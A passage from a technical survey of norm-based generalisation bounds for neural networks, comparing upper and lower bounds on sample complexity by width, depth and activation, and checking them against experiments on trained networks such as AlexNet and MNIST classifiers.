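The lower bound does not rule out a width-free guarantee for networks of small stable rank, because it relies on an example whose stable rank is large. At width 1,000, the example's hidden matrix has a Frobenius norm of about 19 and a stable rank of about 360. The construction also uses inputs that are all at right angles to each other, so they must have at least as many coordinates as there are points. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 coordinates and the training set has 50,000 images, so the construction could not shatter a set of that size.

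The theorem also shows how loose the 2017 bound can be. When only the spectral norm is limited, the (2,1) norm of A can be as large as h × s_1. The 2017 bound then requires on the order of h² × (s_1s_2B/ε)² examples, which is h times the lower bound.

### Frobenius norms and the leftover logarithm

The Frobenius norm of A is at most √h times its spectral norm, so the lower bound suggests that a limit F on the Frobenius norm should be enough. Vardi and colleagues confirm this for every activation function with σ(0) = 0 and slope at most 1. The Rademacher complexity is at most ε once n reaches a constant times

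(F s_2 B/ε)² × (1 + ln³ n).

Even linear predictors need (F s_2 B/ε)² examples to reduce their Rademacher complexity to ε, so this result is tight up to the logarithm. Setting F = √h × s_1 recovers the width lower bound, also up to the logarithm. Together the two theorems settle the dependence on width for high-dimensional inputs.

The ln³ n factor, about 2,600 at a million examples, is unnecessary for ReLU networks. It arises because the proof writes each neuron's weights as a length v times a direction, and must then handle the function σ(vz)/v. For a general activation, this function changes with v, so the proof covers every function of one variable with bounded slope, which multiplies the complexity by (ln n)^(3/2). For the ReLU, σ(vz)/v equals σ(z) for every v, and peeling gives a complexity of at most 2F s_2 B/√n, which is at most ε once n reaches 4(F s_2 B/ε)².

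For other activations, Lei and Xie (2026), in *Towards Initialization-dependent and Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Overparameterized Shallow Neural Networks*, replace the logarithm of n with one of the width. They group the possible weight vectors of each neuron by length, so that lengths within a group differ by at most a factor of 2, and then combine the groups for all neurons. For one output, their bound on the complexity is

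(F s_2/n) × [ (2 + √5) ‖X‖ + c_h ‖X‖_σ ],

where ‖X‖ and ‖X‖_σ are the Frobenius and spectral norms of the input table, and c_h grows as √(ln h). At width 1,000, c_h is about 9.2. Even this logarithm is larger than necessary here. If distances are measured from zero, all neurons have the same groups, so the proof only has to combine about ½ log₂ h of them. That would reduce √(ln h) to the square root of a double logarithm.

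### When the input dimension is fixed

The width lower bound needs more input coordinates than points, whereas most applications have a fixed number of coordinates. For this case, Vardi and colleagues prove a separate lower bound for ReLU networks with limited Frobenius norm. Write T for F s_2 B/ε. Up to logarithms, these networks can shatter at least

min{ hd, T√d }

points, provided that this number exceeds a constant times d. The first term is the number of hidden weights, which the fat-shattering dimension cannot greatly exceed. If T = 1,000, d = 100 and the network is wide, the lower bound is about 10,000 points, while the Frobenius upper bound is of order T², or a million. The two meet only when d reaches T². Vardi and colleagues had no better upper bound for small d and left the question open.

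Results from approximation theory answer part of it. Rescaling the neurons of a ReLU network shows that, at unlimited width, limiting F and s_2 is the same as limiting the path norm, the sum over neurons of |u_j| times the length of the incoming weights, to F s_2. Siegel and Xu (2021), in *Sharp Bounds on the Approximation Rates, Metric Entropy, and n-widths*, proved matching upper and lower bounds on the metric entropy of classes of this kind. As *Stable Minima of ReLU Neural Networks Suffer from the Curse of Dimensionality* (2025) states the upper bound, the entropy is at most of order

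T^(2d/(d+3)),

with a constant that depends on d.

The entropy of a class gives an upper bound on its fat-shattering dimension. If the class shatters m points at scale ε, it contains 2^m functions, any two of which differ by at least 2ε at one of the points. A cover at a slightly smaller scale than ε needs a separate element for each function, so m is at most the base-2 logarithm of the covering number. Conversely, a standard inequality bounds the entropy by the fat-shattering dimension times a logarithm. For wide ReLU networks with bias terms, the fat-shattering dimension therefore grows as T^(2d/(d+3)), up to logarithms and a factor that depends on d.

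This exponent is always below 2, so a fixed dimension reduces the number of points that a network can shatter. For d above 3, the exponent is also above 1, so the lower bound of Vardi and colleagues grows too slowly with T. The factor that depends on d is unknown and could be very large or very small.

Liu, Dadi and Cevher (2024), in *Learning with Norm Constrained, Over-parameterized, Two-layer Neural Networks*, make the dependence on d explicit, but with a slightly larger exponent. Their entropy bound is a universal constant times d × T^(2d/(d+2)) for d of at least 5. They measure incoming weights by the sum of absolute values and limit each input coordinate instead of the input's length. They present the result as an improvement on the bound of Vardi and colleagues, but if constants are ignored, their bound is smaller than T² only when T exceeds d^((d+2)/4).

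| Input dimension d | Sharp exponent 2d/(d+3) | Exponent 2d/(d+2) | T needed for d × T^(2d/(d+2)) to be below T² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.25 | 1.43 | 17 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.67 | 1,000 |
| 20 | 1.74 | 1.82 | 1.4 × 10^7 |
| 100 | 1.94 | 1.96 | 10^51 |

For inputs with a hundred coordinates or more, T² is therefore still the best explicit bound of practical use.

### Activation functions without a corner

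The width lower bound depends on the ReLU's corner at zero. In the example with 2,250 points, each neuron receives a value of only about ±0.013. A smooth activation function is almost linear on such a small range, so the positive and negative values nearly cancel. Replacing the ReLU with z² would reduce the output for label 1 from 0.2 to 0.005.

For some smooth activations, limits on the spectral norms are enough to bound the Rademacher complexity independently of width. For example, when σ(z) = z², the network's output is xᵀQx, where Q is Aᵀ diag(u) A and diag(u) is the diagonal matrix of output weights. Multiplying a matrix by A or its transpose increases its Frobenius norm by at most a factor of s_1, so the Frobenius norm of Q is at most s_1²s_2. The network is therefore a linear predictor on the products of pairs of input coordinates, with a weight vector of length at most s_1²s_2 and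 input vectors of length at most B². Its Rademacher complexity is at most s_1²s_2B²/√n.

Vardi and colleagues extend this to activations with a power series a_1z + a_2z² + … that converges fast enough. The complexity is at most s_2/√n times

|a_1| s_1B + |a_2| (s_1B)² + |a_3| (s_1B)³ + …

One of their examples is a smoothed ReLU whose corner is rounded over a distance of about 1/r. When s_1B = 1, the required number of training examples is (s_2/ε)² times about 4 for r = 1, 3,900 for r = 2 and 1.9 × 10^8 for r = 3. The Frobenius bound for an ordinary ReLU network of width 1,000 gives a factor of at most 4,000, so the smooth bound helps only if the rounded region is about as wide as the range of values the neurons receive. Vardi and colleagues leave open which activations permit width-free bounds and whether the bounds can grow more slowly with the norms.

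Shared weights are another way around the lower bound. For a convolutional hidden layer followed by an ordinary output layer, Vardi and colleagues show that 2q × (s_1s_2B/ε)² examples are enough, where q is the largest number of patches that contain any one input coordinate. A 3 × 3 filter that moves one pixel at a time has q = 9, regardless of the size of the image. They do not know whether the factor of q is necessary. (Max-pooling instead of the output layer brings in the logarithm of the width discussed earlier.)

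### Measuring each neuron separately

A more detailed bound treats the neurons one at a time. Neyshabur, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Understanding the Role of Over-Parametrization in Generalization of Neural Networks*, limit the length of neuron j's outgoing weights to α_j, and the distance of its incoming weights from their initial value to β_j. For a ReLU network with one output, the Rademacher complexity of the ramp losses is at most

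(4.8/(γn)) × Σ α_j (β_j ‖X‖ + p_j),

where p_j is the length of the vector of values that neuron j would receive on the n examples with its initial weights.

The gain over the 2017 bound comes from multiplying α_j and β_j before adding, whereas that bound in effect multiplies the length of the whole output vector by the sum of the β_j. Suppose A has the form used in the ten-layer example, with width 1,000, spectral norm 1 and a Frobenius norm of 2 spread evenly over its rows, and u has length 1, also spread evenly. With zero initial weights, the sum of the products α_jβ_j is 2, while the spectral complexity is about 69.

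Neyshabur and colleagues also prove that this sum is necessary in a bound on Rademacher complexity. For zero initial weights and d = h ≤ n, some inputs give a complexity of at least a constant times Σ α_jβ_j ‖X‖/n. This holds even if the spectral norm of A is at most the largest β_j, so adding this limit to the per-neuron limits does not improve the bound. If each α_j is s_2/√h and each β_j is s_1, the lower bound becomes s_1s_2√h ‖X‖/n, which is √h times the one in the 2017 paper. Because this result concerns Rademacher complexity, it does not by itself prove that wider networks need more examples, though the later fat-shattering theorem does so for inputs with more coordinates.

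The upper bound assumes that the α_j and β_j are fixed before training. Extending it to all possible values adds a term of order √(h/n), which Neyshabur and colleagues suspected might be an artefact of the proof. Lei and Xie confirm this by proving a bound without the term. Their bound uses the sum over neurons of |u_j| times the distance that neuron j's incoming weights have moved, and it holds for any activation with bounded slope. Apart from the contribution of the initial weights, it depends only logarithmically on the width.

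### Distance from a non-zero starting matrix

Measuring the weights from their initial values instead of from zero can make a bound much smaller. For a linear predictor with one output, the starting point doesn't affect the complexity, because it only shifts the set of permitted weights. Magen and Shamir show that the starting point can affect the complexity for matrices if the function applied after the matrix can be arbitrary.

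These results concern functions f(Ax), where f is a fixed function of the whole vector Ax with slope at most 1, the inputs have length at most 1, and A is within Frobenius distance F of a matrix A_0. If A_0 is zero, the number of examples sufficient for accuracy ε does not depend on the width or input dimension, but it is exponential in F²/ε², up to a logarithm in the exponent. The upper bound holds because at most F²/ε² singular values of A can exceed ε. Dropping the others changes the output by at most ε and leaves a function of at most F²/ε² variables. The class of all functions of that many variables with bounded slope is exponentially large in their number, but its size does not depend on the width or input dimension. A matching construction shows that the exponential growth is unavoidable.

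If A_0 is not zero, there may be no limit that is independent of the network's size. For every m and every ε up to ¼, Magen and Shamir construct a matrix A_0 with spectral norm 2√2 ε and a function f for which F = 1 is enough to shatter m points. The construction has width 2m and m + 1 input coordinates. A_0 maps each input to a code for its position in the list of points. Changing half of one column of A adds a code for the full list of labels, and f uses the first code to find the input's label in the second. The 2017 bound is consistent with this result because the (2,1) norm of such a change can be as large as √m.

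These impossibility results apply to uniform convergence, and learning can succeed without it. If f is a convex loss function, stochastic gradient descent finds a matrix whose expected loss is within F/√n of the best possible. With F = 1, a hundred examples are enough for an excess loss of 0.1, whatever the dimensions of the matrix. Yet Magen and Shamir show that for some convex f, the class can shatter arbitrarily many points.

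Ordinary networks escape the impossibility result because they apply the activation function to each neuron separately. Daniely and Granot (2022), in *On the Sample Complexity of Two-Layer Networks*, prove that for any such activation with slope at most 1, the number of examples needed is at most of order

s_2² B² (F² + S_0²)/ε²,

where S_0 is the spectral norm of A_0, up to logarithms that include one of the width. This answers a question that Vardi and colleagues had left open. The proof estimates each neuron's contribution independently, which is impossible if the activation mixes neurons. Daniely and Granot also construct a mixing activation with slope at most 32 for which the number of shattered points grows in proportion to the width. For smooth activations, Magen and Shamir remove even the logarithm of the width, but their bound contains the product of F and S_0 where the other has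 only a sum of squares.

The dependence on S_0 is necessary in general. If σ is the identity and F is zero, the class still contains linear predictors with weights of length up to s_2S_0. Lei and Xie prove a corresponding lower bound for ReLU networks. If F is at least r, the length of the shortest row of A_0, the Rademacher complexity is at least a constant times

(s_2/n) × [ (F − r) ‖X‖ + ‖σ(A_0X)‖_F ].

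Their upper bound has the same two terms as the lower bound, apart from constants, r and the additional c_h‖X‖_σ. When F is well above r, the two bounds agree up to a constant factor if the stable rank of the inputs is at least of order ln h, and up to a factor of order √(ln h) otherwise.

The term with A_0 can reintroduce a dependence on width. Initial weights are often drawn independently from a normal distribution with variance 2/d, which makes the spectral norm of A_0 about √2 × (1 + √(h/d)). With 1,000 input coordinates and 100,000 neurons, S_0² is about 240, compared with about 2 for a very narrow network. The lower bound grows in the same way, since ‖σ(A_0X)‖_F is about √(h/d) × ‖X‖. But this is again a lower bound on Rademacher complexity, so it does not show that a wider network with random initial weights needs more examples.

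## How far are the bounds for deep networks from the known lower bounds?

The upper and lower bounds are far apart for deep networks, especially in their dependence on the depth L, although they nearly match for networks with one hidden layer. The 2017 upper bound requires a number of examples proportional to L³, but no known lower bound multiplies the product of the norms by a power of L.

In this section, S is the product of the spectral norms s_1 × … × s_L and P is the product of the Frobenius norms. Unless stated otherwise, the networks have one output and no bias terms. The width h counts only neurons, so the inputs may have more than h coordinates.

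A shattered set limits every uniform convergence bound. Suppose a class shatters m points at scale γ, and the training set contains at most m/2 of them. Some network in the class then fits all the training examples with margin γ and misclassifies the rest of the m points. If all m points are equally likely, its test error is at least ½. A bound that uses only the class and the training margins must hold for this network, so it needs more than m/2 examples to guarantee a test error below ½.

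### The reduction to linear predictors

Bartlett and colleagues derive their lower bound, Theorem 3.4, by showing that deep ReLU networks include the linear predictors, since a network of any depth can compute the inner product of a fixed vector a with the input x.

1. The first layer has two neurons, with weights a and −a. After the ReLU, one neuron holds the positive part of the inner product and the other holds the negative part.
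2. Each middle layer copies both numbers. The ReLU does not change them, because neither is negative.
3. The last layer subtracts the second number from the first.

The first and last layers have spectral norms of √2 × ‖a‖ and √2, and each middle layer has a spectral norm of 1, so S is 2‖a‖. A class that limits only S therefore contains every linear predictor with weights of length up to S/2, and its Rademacher complexity is at least

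c × S‖X‖/n.

The printed theorem omits the 1/n, although the paper's definition of Rademacher complexity includes it. The proof uses the Khintchine–Kahane inequality, whose best constant gives c = 1/(2√2), so for inputs of length B the lower bound is about 0.35 × SB/√n. With the norms of the ten-layer example, that is about 0.35/√n, while the main term of the 2017 upper bound is 2,000/√n even without constants and logarithms.

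The theorem holds for every data set. It has to use the product of the matrices' norms rather than the norm of their product. For example, a ReLU network with first-layer weights 1 and −1 and output weights (1, 1) computes |x| for a number x, although the product of its two matrices is zero.

The construction also shows that the upper bound can grow with depth even when the predictor stays the same, because each copying layer added to a linear predictor increases its spectral complexity. With zero reference matrices, the spectral complexity is about 116‖a‖ for ten layers and 4,000‖a‖ for a hundred.

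### Ultra-thin networks

In a network with one neuron per layer, all the norms of each layer are equal, so the correction factor in the 2017 bound depends only on depth. For L layers it is exactly L^(3/2). With a hundred layers the factor is 1,000, which multiplies the required number of examples by a million.

This is a special case of the earlier networks with rank-one layers. Such a network computes only a constant times the ReLU of a linear predictor, whatever its depth, so the Rademacher complexity of the class is at most 2SB/√n, with no depth factor. For this class, the L^(3/2) factor and the √L in the peeling bound of Golowich and colleagues are both artefacts.

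This class can still shatter (SB/2γ)² points at every depth if the inputs have enough coordinates. For m orthogonal inputs of length B, a first weight vector of length at most 2γ√m/B can give 2γ on the inputs labelled high and 0 on the others. This length is at most S when m ≤ (SB/2γ)².

The artefact affects every network for which the 2017 correction factor takes its minimum value. With zero reference matrices, this minimum is L^(3/2), reached only when every layer's (2,1) norm equals its spectral norm. The (2,1) norm exceeds the Frobenius norm, and therefore the spectral norm, whenever two or more rows are non-zero, so each matrix must have a single non-zero row. Networks made of such matrices are ultra-thin, apart from neurons that do nothing.

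This does not prove that the depth factor is unnecessary for wider networks. A better theorem might have a factor that equals 1 for ultra-thin networks but grows with depth when each layer has many active neurons.

### A power of the width

Theorem 7 of Golowich and colleagues limits the Schatten p-norm of each layer. If S_p is the product of these limits, then for some data and some loss with slope at most 1/γ, the Rademacher complexity is at least a constant times

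S_p B × h^(1/2 − 1/p)/(γ√n)

for p of at least 2. For smaller p, the power of h disappears. At width 1,000, the additional factor is 1 for Frobenius norms, 5.6 for p = 4 and 31.6 for spectral norms.

The construction uses only h different inputs, each with one coordinate equal to B and the rest equal to zero. The first weight matrix is diagonal, with one adjustable weight per input. The network then takes the largest coordinate and multiplies it by constants. Each input occurs about n/h times, so its random signs add up to about √(n/h) in size. The h weights can be chosen separately to fit these h sums, for a total of about √(hn). A limit on the spectral norm allows this full total, because a diagonal matrix can have h entries of size 1 and still have spectral norm 1. A limit on the Frobenius norm forces the entries down to 1/√h, which removes the factor of √h from the total.

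The argument depends on taking the largest coordinate. A ReLU network could add the coordinates instead, but an output row of length 1 would have to give each a weight of only 1/√h, and the gain would again disappear. With one layer, the maximum can be part of the loss, but then the network has a vector output. In deeper networks, the maximum has to be an activation function that mixes neurons. The theorem also applies only to Rademacher complexity.

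The lower bound of Vardi and colleagues for one hidden layer, based on a matrix of random signs, avoids these limitations and extends easily to any depth. The output of the network in that construction is never negative, so further layers with one neuron and a weight of 1 pass it on unchanged. Deep ReLU networks with one output can therefore shatter at least a constant times

h × (SB/γ)²

points, if this number is at least of order h and the inputs have enough coordinates. The earlier example with 2,250 points at width 1,000 therefore works at every depth from two upwards.

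The same network gives the power of h in Theorem 7 for other Schatten norms. The h singular values of the random matrix are nearly equal, so its Schatten p-norm is about h^(1/p) times its spectral norm. The number of shattered points is therefore of order h^(1 − 2/p) × (S_p B/γ)². The exponent of h is twice that in Theorem 7 because the number of examples is proportional to the square of the complexity.

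The known lower bounds still depend on the ReLU's kink at zero. For deep networks with power activations such as z², Vardi and colleagues prove generalisation bounds that depend on spectral norms and not on width.

The 2019 lower bound of Daniely and Granot applies to inputs with few coordinates. It is about d² points at a constant margin for inputs of length √d. With d = 1,000, that is about a million points, or roughly one for each weight in a square layer. Because the width h and the input length B both grow with d, the d² could stand for h², B⁴ or h × B². Only h × B² agrees with the form h × (SB/γ)².

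### A disputed claim about depth

In the introduction to a 2023 paper, Sellke writes that a polynomial dependence on depth in spectral-norm bounds "cannot be avoided in general", and cites Theorem 5.1 of Golowich and colleagues. The only theorem in Section 5 of their preprint is Theorem 7, which contains a power of the width but no power of the depth. In its construction, every layer after the first only multiplies by a constant, so it could not show an effect of depth.

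Sellke's numbering follows the journal version, where the first theorem of Section 3 is Theorem 3.1, so Theorem 5.1 is most likely Theorem 7 renumbered. The abstract of the 2020 journal article by Golowich and colleagues also includes no lower bound on the dependence on depth. Unless the journal text contains a stronger theorem, the citation supports a necessary factor of √h but no claim about L. Sellke's own upper bound does not rely on the cited claim.

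There is also a reason why the usual constructions cannot produce a depth factor. Suppose a network class shatters m inputs of length B that are all at right angles to one another. To make every output high, or else to make every output low, some network must have an output of size at least γ on all m inputs. The output on x_i is at most s_2 × … × s_L times the length of A_1x_i. Because the inputs are at right angles, the squared lengths of the vectors A_1x_i add up to at most B² times the squared Frobenius norm of A_1, which is at most hs_1². Hence

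mγ² ≤ h × S²B², so m ≤ h × (SB/γ)².

This matches the extended lower bound of Vardi and colleagues up to a constant, with no dependence on depth. Any construction that shatters more points must use correlated inputs.

### Output scale or richness?

Nong and Ledent object more generally to lower bounds of this type, including that of Bartlett and colleagues. They argue that these bounds reflect the size of the outputs more than the complexity of the class, and that they do not cover networks whose spectral norms are of order 1 or whose loss is bounded.

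If the input has one coordinate and always equals B, the class can vary only a single output between −SB and SB. Its Rademacher complexity is then about 0.8 × SB/√n. For ten layers with spectral norms of 2 and B = 1, S is 1,024, and reducing this complexity to 0.1 takes about 67 million examples, even though the class can shatter only one point.

The objection is weaker when the inputs have many coordinates. With the same norms and γ = 1, ultra-thin networks can shatter 512², or about 262,000, different points. This is a real limit on learning, but it requires at least that many input coordinates. With 1,000 coordinates, ultra-thin networks can shatter only about 1,000 points, however large S is. For twenty layers, the construction would need about 2.7 × 10^11 coordinates. The lower bounds therefore establish an exponential dependence on depth only if the input dimension can also grow exponentially.

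For a network of fixed size, counting the weights rules out such exponential growth, because S then appears only inside a logarithm.

Nong and Ledent do not mention Theorem 7 of Golowich and colleagues, but the objection applies to part of it. The construction has h distinct inputs, and the network can output either 0 or SB on each. It therefore shatters h points when γ is at most SB/2, so the factor of √h reflects a richer class. But it cannot shatter more than h points, however large SB/γ becomes, so the rest of the bound measures only the scale of the outputs.

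In the ten-layer example, S = B = γ = 1, so the outputs lie between −1 and 1 and leave almost no room for a margin of 1 on both sides of a threshold. None of the lower-bound constructions shatters a useful number of points in this case. The 2017 bound requires four million examples before constants and logarithms, but no one has proved that such a network needs even a thousand. The lower bounds become informative only when γ is well below SB.

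### Where depth does matter

Depth has a proved effect on the VC dimension, which ignores margins and norms. Bartlett, Harvey, Liaw and Mehrabian (2019), in *Nearly-tight VC-dimension and Pseudodimension Bounds for Piecewise Linear Neural Networks*, showed that the largest VC dimension of ReLU networks with W weights and L layers lies between constant multiples of

WL × ln(W/L) and WL × ln W.

For ten million weights in ten layers, the logarithms in the lower and upper bounds are 13.8 and 16.1, so almost all the uncertainty is in the constants. The network constructed to prove the lower bound stores many labels in the binary digits of individual weights and uses successive layers to read them out, so extra layers let the same number of weights encode more labels.

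Limiting the spectral norms does not reduce the VC dimension. Dividing each weight matrix of a ReLU network by its spectral norm leaves every predicted label unchanged, provided the biases are represented by weights on a constant input. A class of networks with W weights, L layers and all spectral norms equal to 1 can therefore still label about WL points in every possible way, which is of order L²h² points for layers of width h.

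By a weight-counting argument, a network can shatter at most about W × ln(LSB/γ) points at scale γ. Shattering WL points with S = 1 therefore requires the logarithm to be at least of order L, so γ must be smaller than B by a factor exponential in the depth. At such margins, the norm-based bounds are far larger than the VC dimension.

A milder dependence on depth appears at margins that are only polynomially small. It follows from replacing width with depth. If the Lh neurons of a network with one hidden layer are divided into L groups of h, a deep network can evaluate one group per layer while carrying the input forward and adding the results to a running total. Because the ReLU sets negative numbers to zero, the deep network stores the positive and negative parts of each carried number separately.

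Suppose each group's incoming matrix has spectral norm at most 1/√L, and its outgoing weights have length at most 1/√L. Then each of the L layers has spectral norm at most √(1 + 2/L), and the product of these norms stays below e at any depth. S, which also includes splitting the input at the start and subtracting the two totals at the end, is less than 6.

For inputs with h coordinates, the fixed-dimension lower bound of Vardi and colleagues implies that the original wide network can shatter about Lh² points, up to logarithmic factors, at a sufficiently small margin. The deep network, with its weights scaled down, shatters the same points. It has about 3h neurons per layer, and SB/γ is of order L² × h^(3/2). The number of shattered points is proportional to the depth even though S stays bounded.

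The deep network has about 9Lh² weights, so in this regime the error bound from counting weights is tight up to constants and logarithms, and its √L factor is necessary.

The next table applies these results to square networks with ten layers, 1,000 input coordinates, width 1,000 and a bounded S. It omits constants and logarithms, except for ln(B/γ) in the last row, which contributes a factor of L. The 2017 column uses the largest (2,1) norms that the spectral norms permit.

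| B/γ | Points shattered, at least | Upper bound from counting weights | 2017 upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| √h, about 32 | 10^6 | 10^7 | 10^12 |
| L² × h^(3/2), about 3 × 10^6 | 10^7 | 10^7 | 10^22 |
| Exponential in the depth | 10^8 | 10^8 | Far larger |

In the first row, which uses the result of Daniely and Granot, the remaining uncertainty is a factor of ten, which equals the depth. In the other rows, the lower bound matches the number of weights.

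If S is bounded, depth can add only a limited amount of richness. Golowich and colleagues note that every such network is a function with Lipschitz constant at most S. Covering all such functions gives a sample size of order (SB/γ)^d for inputs with d coordinates, whatever the depth or width. When SB/γ = 10, this is about 1,000 examples for d = 3 and 10^100 for d = 100, so the limit matters only in very low dimensions.

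### The remaining gaps

The final comparison is for high-dimensional inputs and a fixed accuracy. Let K be the largest ratio of (2,1) norm to spectral norm in any layer, and r the largest stable rank.

The lower bounds for these restricted classes come from the random-sign network with fewer active neurons. If only K neurons of the first layer are active, its (2,1) norm is at most K times its spectral norm, and the network shatters on the order of K(SB/γ)² points. If only r are active, the layer's stable rank is at most r, and the network shatters on the order of r(SB/γ)² points. Each later layer has a single active neuron, so it satisfies either limit.

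Two competing upper bounds apply when Frobenius norms are combined with spectral norms. The 2017 bound gives hrL³, since the squared (2,1) norm is at most h times the squared Frobenius norm. Sellke's bound gives r^(L−1) if r is at least 4, because each layer except the last can contribute a factor of r to P²/S².

All entries omit constants. The first four rows are in units of (SB/γ)² examples and the last is in units of (PB/γ)².

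| Limits on the weights | Best norm-based upper bound | Best lower bound | Gap in logarithms | Gap in width | Gap in depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral norms only | h²L³, with logarithms | h | Width and sample size | h | L³ |
| Spectral and (2,1) norms | K²L³, with logarithms | K | Width and sample size | K, which is at most h | L³ |
| Spectral and Frobenius norms, 2017 bound | hrL³, with logarithms | r | Width and sample size | h | L³ |
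| Spectral and Frobenius norms, Sellke's bound | r^(L−1) | r | None | None | r^(L−2) |
| Frobenius norms only | L | 1 | None | None | L |

The logarithms in the third row disappear if the inputs have at most about h coordinates, because the PAC-Bayes bound with the sharper noise estimate then gives the same hrL³ without them. A bound based on the number of weights can be tighter than any of the norm-based entries when the margin is small and the input dimension is moderate.

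With one hidden layer, the extra factor of K in the second row is an artefact. The squared Frobenius norm of a matrix is at most its spectral norm times its (2,1) norm, so K(SB/γ)² examples are enough under the Frobenius bound, which matches the lower bound. No comparable argument is known for deeper networks, where the Frobenius bound contains the product of the ratios of all the layers.

An upper bound of order h(SB/γ)², with no depth factor and no logarithms, would be consistent with all the lower bounds for deep ReLU networks described here. The examples in which greater depth lets a network shatter more points do not contradict it, because their margins are so small that (SB/γ)² exceeds the number of points.

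## Would tighter factors explain why trained networks generalise?

The known lower bounds do not rule out an upper bound with no logarithms and no depth factor. Proving one would settle a question about classes of networks, but it might not explain why the networks people train have low test error. To explain that, a bound would have to be not far above the real error and rise and fall with it. Experiments suggest that removing the logarithms and the depth factor would achieve neither.

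### The AlexNet experiments

Bartlett and colleagues trained AlexNet, a convolutional image classifier from 2012, on the CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and MNIST image datasets. They used plain stochastic gradient descent with a step size of 0.01, without weight decay, batch normalisation or any other regularisation, and kept these settings throughout. They also trained the network on random labels, which it can memorise but which are impossible to predict for new images.

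On CIFAR-10, the product of the spectral norms closely followed the gap between test and training error during training, while the Euclidean norm of the weights did not. The product kept growing after the gap had levelled off, but dividing it by the margins removed this growth.

Bartlett and colleagues compared data sets by dividing each training example's margin by R‖X‖/n, where R is the spectral complexity. Larger normalised margins mean a smaller bound. The margins were by far the largest for MNIST, followed by CIFAR-10. They were much smaller for CIFAR-10 with random labels, and slightly smaller still for MNIST with random labels. This order matches the difficulty of the tasks. CIFAR-100 is less convincing, because its margins looked like those of CIFAR-10 with random labels. Bartlett and colleagues consider this consistent with the high test error on CIFAR-100, but a network can still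 learn to predict CIFAR-100 labels better than chance, which is impossible with random labels.

These experiments test whether the bound correlates with difficulty, not whether its value is realistic. They also cannot test the logarithms or the depth factor, because a theorem without any of these factors would have ranked the data sets in the same order. The architecture was essentially the same throughout, so the logarithm of the width hardly changed. The correction factor equals L^(3/2) times an average of the layers' norm ratios, so removing L^(3/2) would rescale the margins equally for every data set. The logarithm of the sample size also differs little, at 10.8 for the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 and 11.0 for the 60,000 of MNIST.

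### Rankings of many networks

In a much broader test, *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2020) trained more than 10,000 convolutional networks with different depths, widths, learning rates and other settings. They tested how well more than 40 measures predicted which networks would generalise better. A measure based on the product of spectral norms, similar to the 2017 bound, had a strong negative correlation with the generalisation gap, so it tended to rank the networks the wrong way round. Measures of sharpness, meaning how much the loss rises when the weights change slightly, did best.

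Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues (2020) argue in *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* that this method of averaging correlations over many settings can hide the settings in which a measure fails, and that a measure's worst case matters more. This criticism casts more doubt on the measures that did well than on the negative result for spectral norms. A different depth factor could change how a bound ranks networks of different depths, but not how it ranks networks that differ only in learning rate or batch size.

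### How far above 1 are the bounds?

For VGG-19, the 2017 expression was about 10^15 even without the depth factor and the logarithms, so removing them from the theorem would not bring the bound close to 1.

*On Measuring Excess Capacity in Neural Networks* gives a value for a related norm-based bound on an 18-layer residual network trained on CIFAR-10. We can estimate how much tighter factors would help by dividing that value by a generous allowance for each factor. The allowance of 12 for the width logarithm is enough for layers with about 80,000 values.

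| Factors removed | Bound on the Rademacher complexity |
|---|---|
| None | 10^10 |
| Logarithms of the sample size (10.8) and the width (12) | 8 × 10^7 |
| Also L^(3/2), which is 76 | 10^6 |
| Also the constant 72 from the 2017 theorem | 14,000 |

Removing the logarithms, the depth factor and the constant would eliminate nearly six of the ten orders of magnitude. The norms alone would still leave the bound at about 14,000, and it must be below 1 to be useful. Removing only the logarithms and the depth factor would leave it at about a million.

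More recent bounds have not closed this gap. Ledent and colleagues evaluated their rank-based bounds on fully connected networks trained on MNIST and on convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-10 networks had three convolutional and five fully connected layers, with widths of up to 1,000, and training held every spectral norm at 1. Even the parameter-counting bound they used for comparison is at least 22 for the widest network, since the fully connected part alone has more than three million weights. Ledent and colleagues describe earlier norm-based bounds as vacuous "by large margins". Nong and Ledent, whose bounds for sparse weights have the same problem, say that all uniform convergence bounds without data-dependent priors share it. (Such a prior uses part of the data to choose the distribution over weights from which a PAC-Bayes bound measures distance.)

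Bounds below 1 exist for some practical networks, but they usually apply to compressed or randomised versions of those networks. Nong and Ledent cite one for randomised networks with two layers, and note that converting it into a bound for an ordinary network brings back a factor that depends on the width.

The rank-based bounds capture the effect of width better than a parameter count. In the CIFAR-10 experiments, they grew in proportion to the width between 100 and 300, stayed roughly level up to 700, as the test error did, and then began to rise again. The parameter count grew throughout. In the widest network, the best version of the bound often used the number of parameters in the convolutional layers instead of their norms. Ledent and colleagues attribute this partly to the large spectral norms of these layers, which apply the same weights to many patches.

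Both teams leave out the constants and most of the logarithms when they evaluate their bounds. This is standard practice, partly because many papers do not state their constants, but it can greatly understate how many examples a bound needs. In the ten-layer example, where every spectral norm is 1, the main term of the rank-based bound falls below 1 at 80,000 examples. With the constants and logarithms that Ledent and colleagues prove for norms fixed in advance, it falls below 1 only at about 1.9 × 10^15 examples, slightly more than the 1.5 × 10^15 for the 2017 bound as published. In trained networks whose spectral norms are not constrained to 1, the norms can keep a bound far above 1 even when constants and logarithms are left out, as with VGG-19.

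### Bounds that grow with the training set

A bound that is too large can still be informative if it shrinks at the same rate as the test error. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, found that spectral-norm bounds can instead grow as the training set grows.

The experiments used fully connected networks with five layers of width 1,024, trained on different numbers of MNIST images. Training processed one image at a time and stopped once the network classified 99% of the training images with a margin of at least 10. This rule makes the networks comparable because it fixes the margin in the bound.

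The test error fell as n^(−0.43). The product of the spectral norms grew roughly in proportion to n, and the distance of the weights from their initial values grew at least as n^0.4. This growth outweighed the 1/√n factor in the bounds, so both the 2017 bound and the PAC-Bayes bound of Neyshabur and colleagues grew at least as n^0.68. At these rates, 16 times as much data would reduce the test error to about 30% of its previous value but make the bounds more than six times as large.

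Nagarajan and Kolter left out logarithmic factors and held depth and width fixed, so neither the logarithm of n nor the depth and width factors can be responsible for this growth. A bound based on a plain parameter count would at least have fallen as 1/√n.

The result depends partly on how the network is trained, since the bounds behaved better with larger batches. But choosing a larger margin did not remove the growth with n, and the distance from the initial weights increased with n even under a squared loss, which does not push the outputs towards infinity.

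### A classifier that uniform convergence cannot explain

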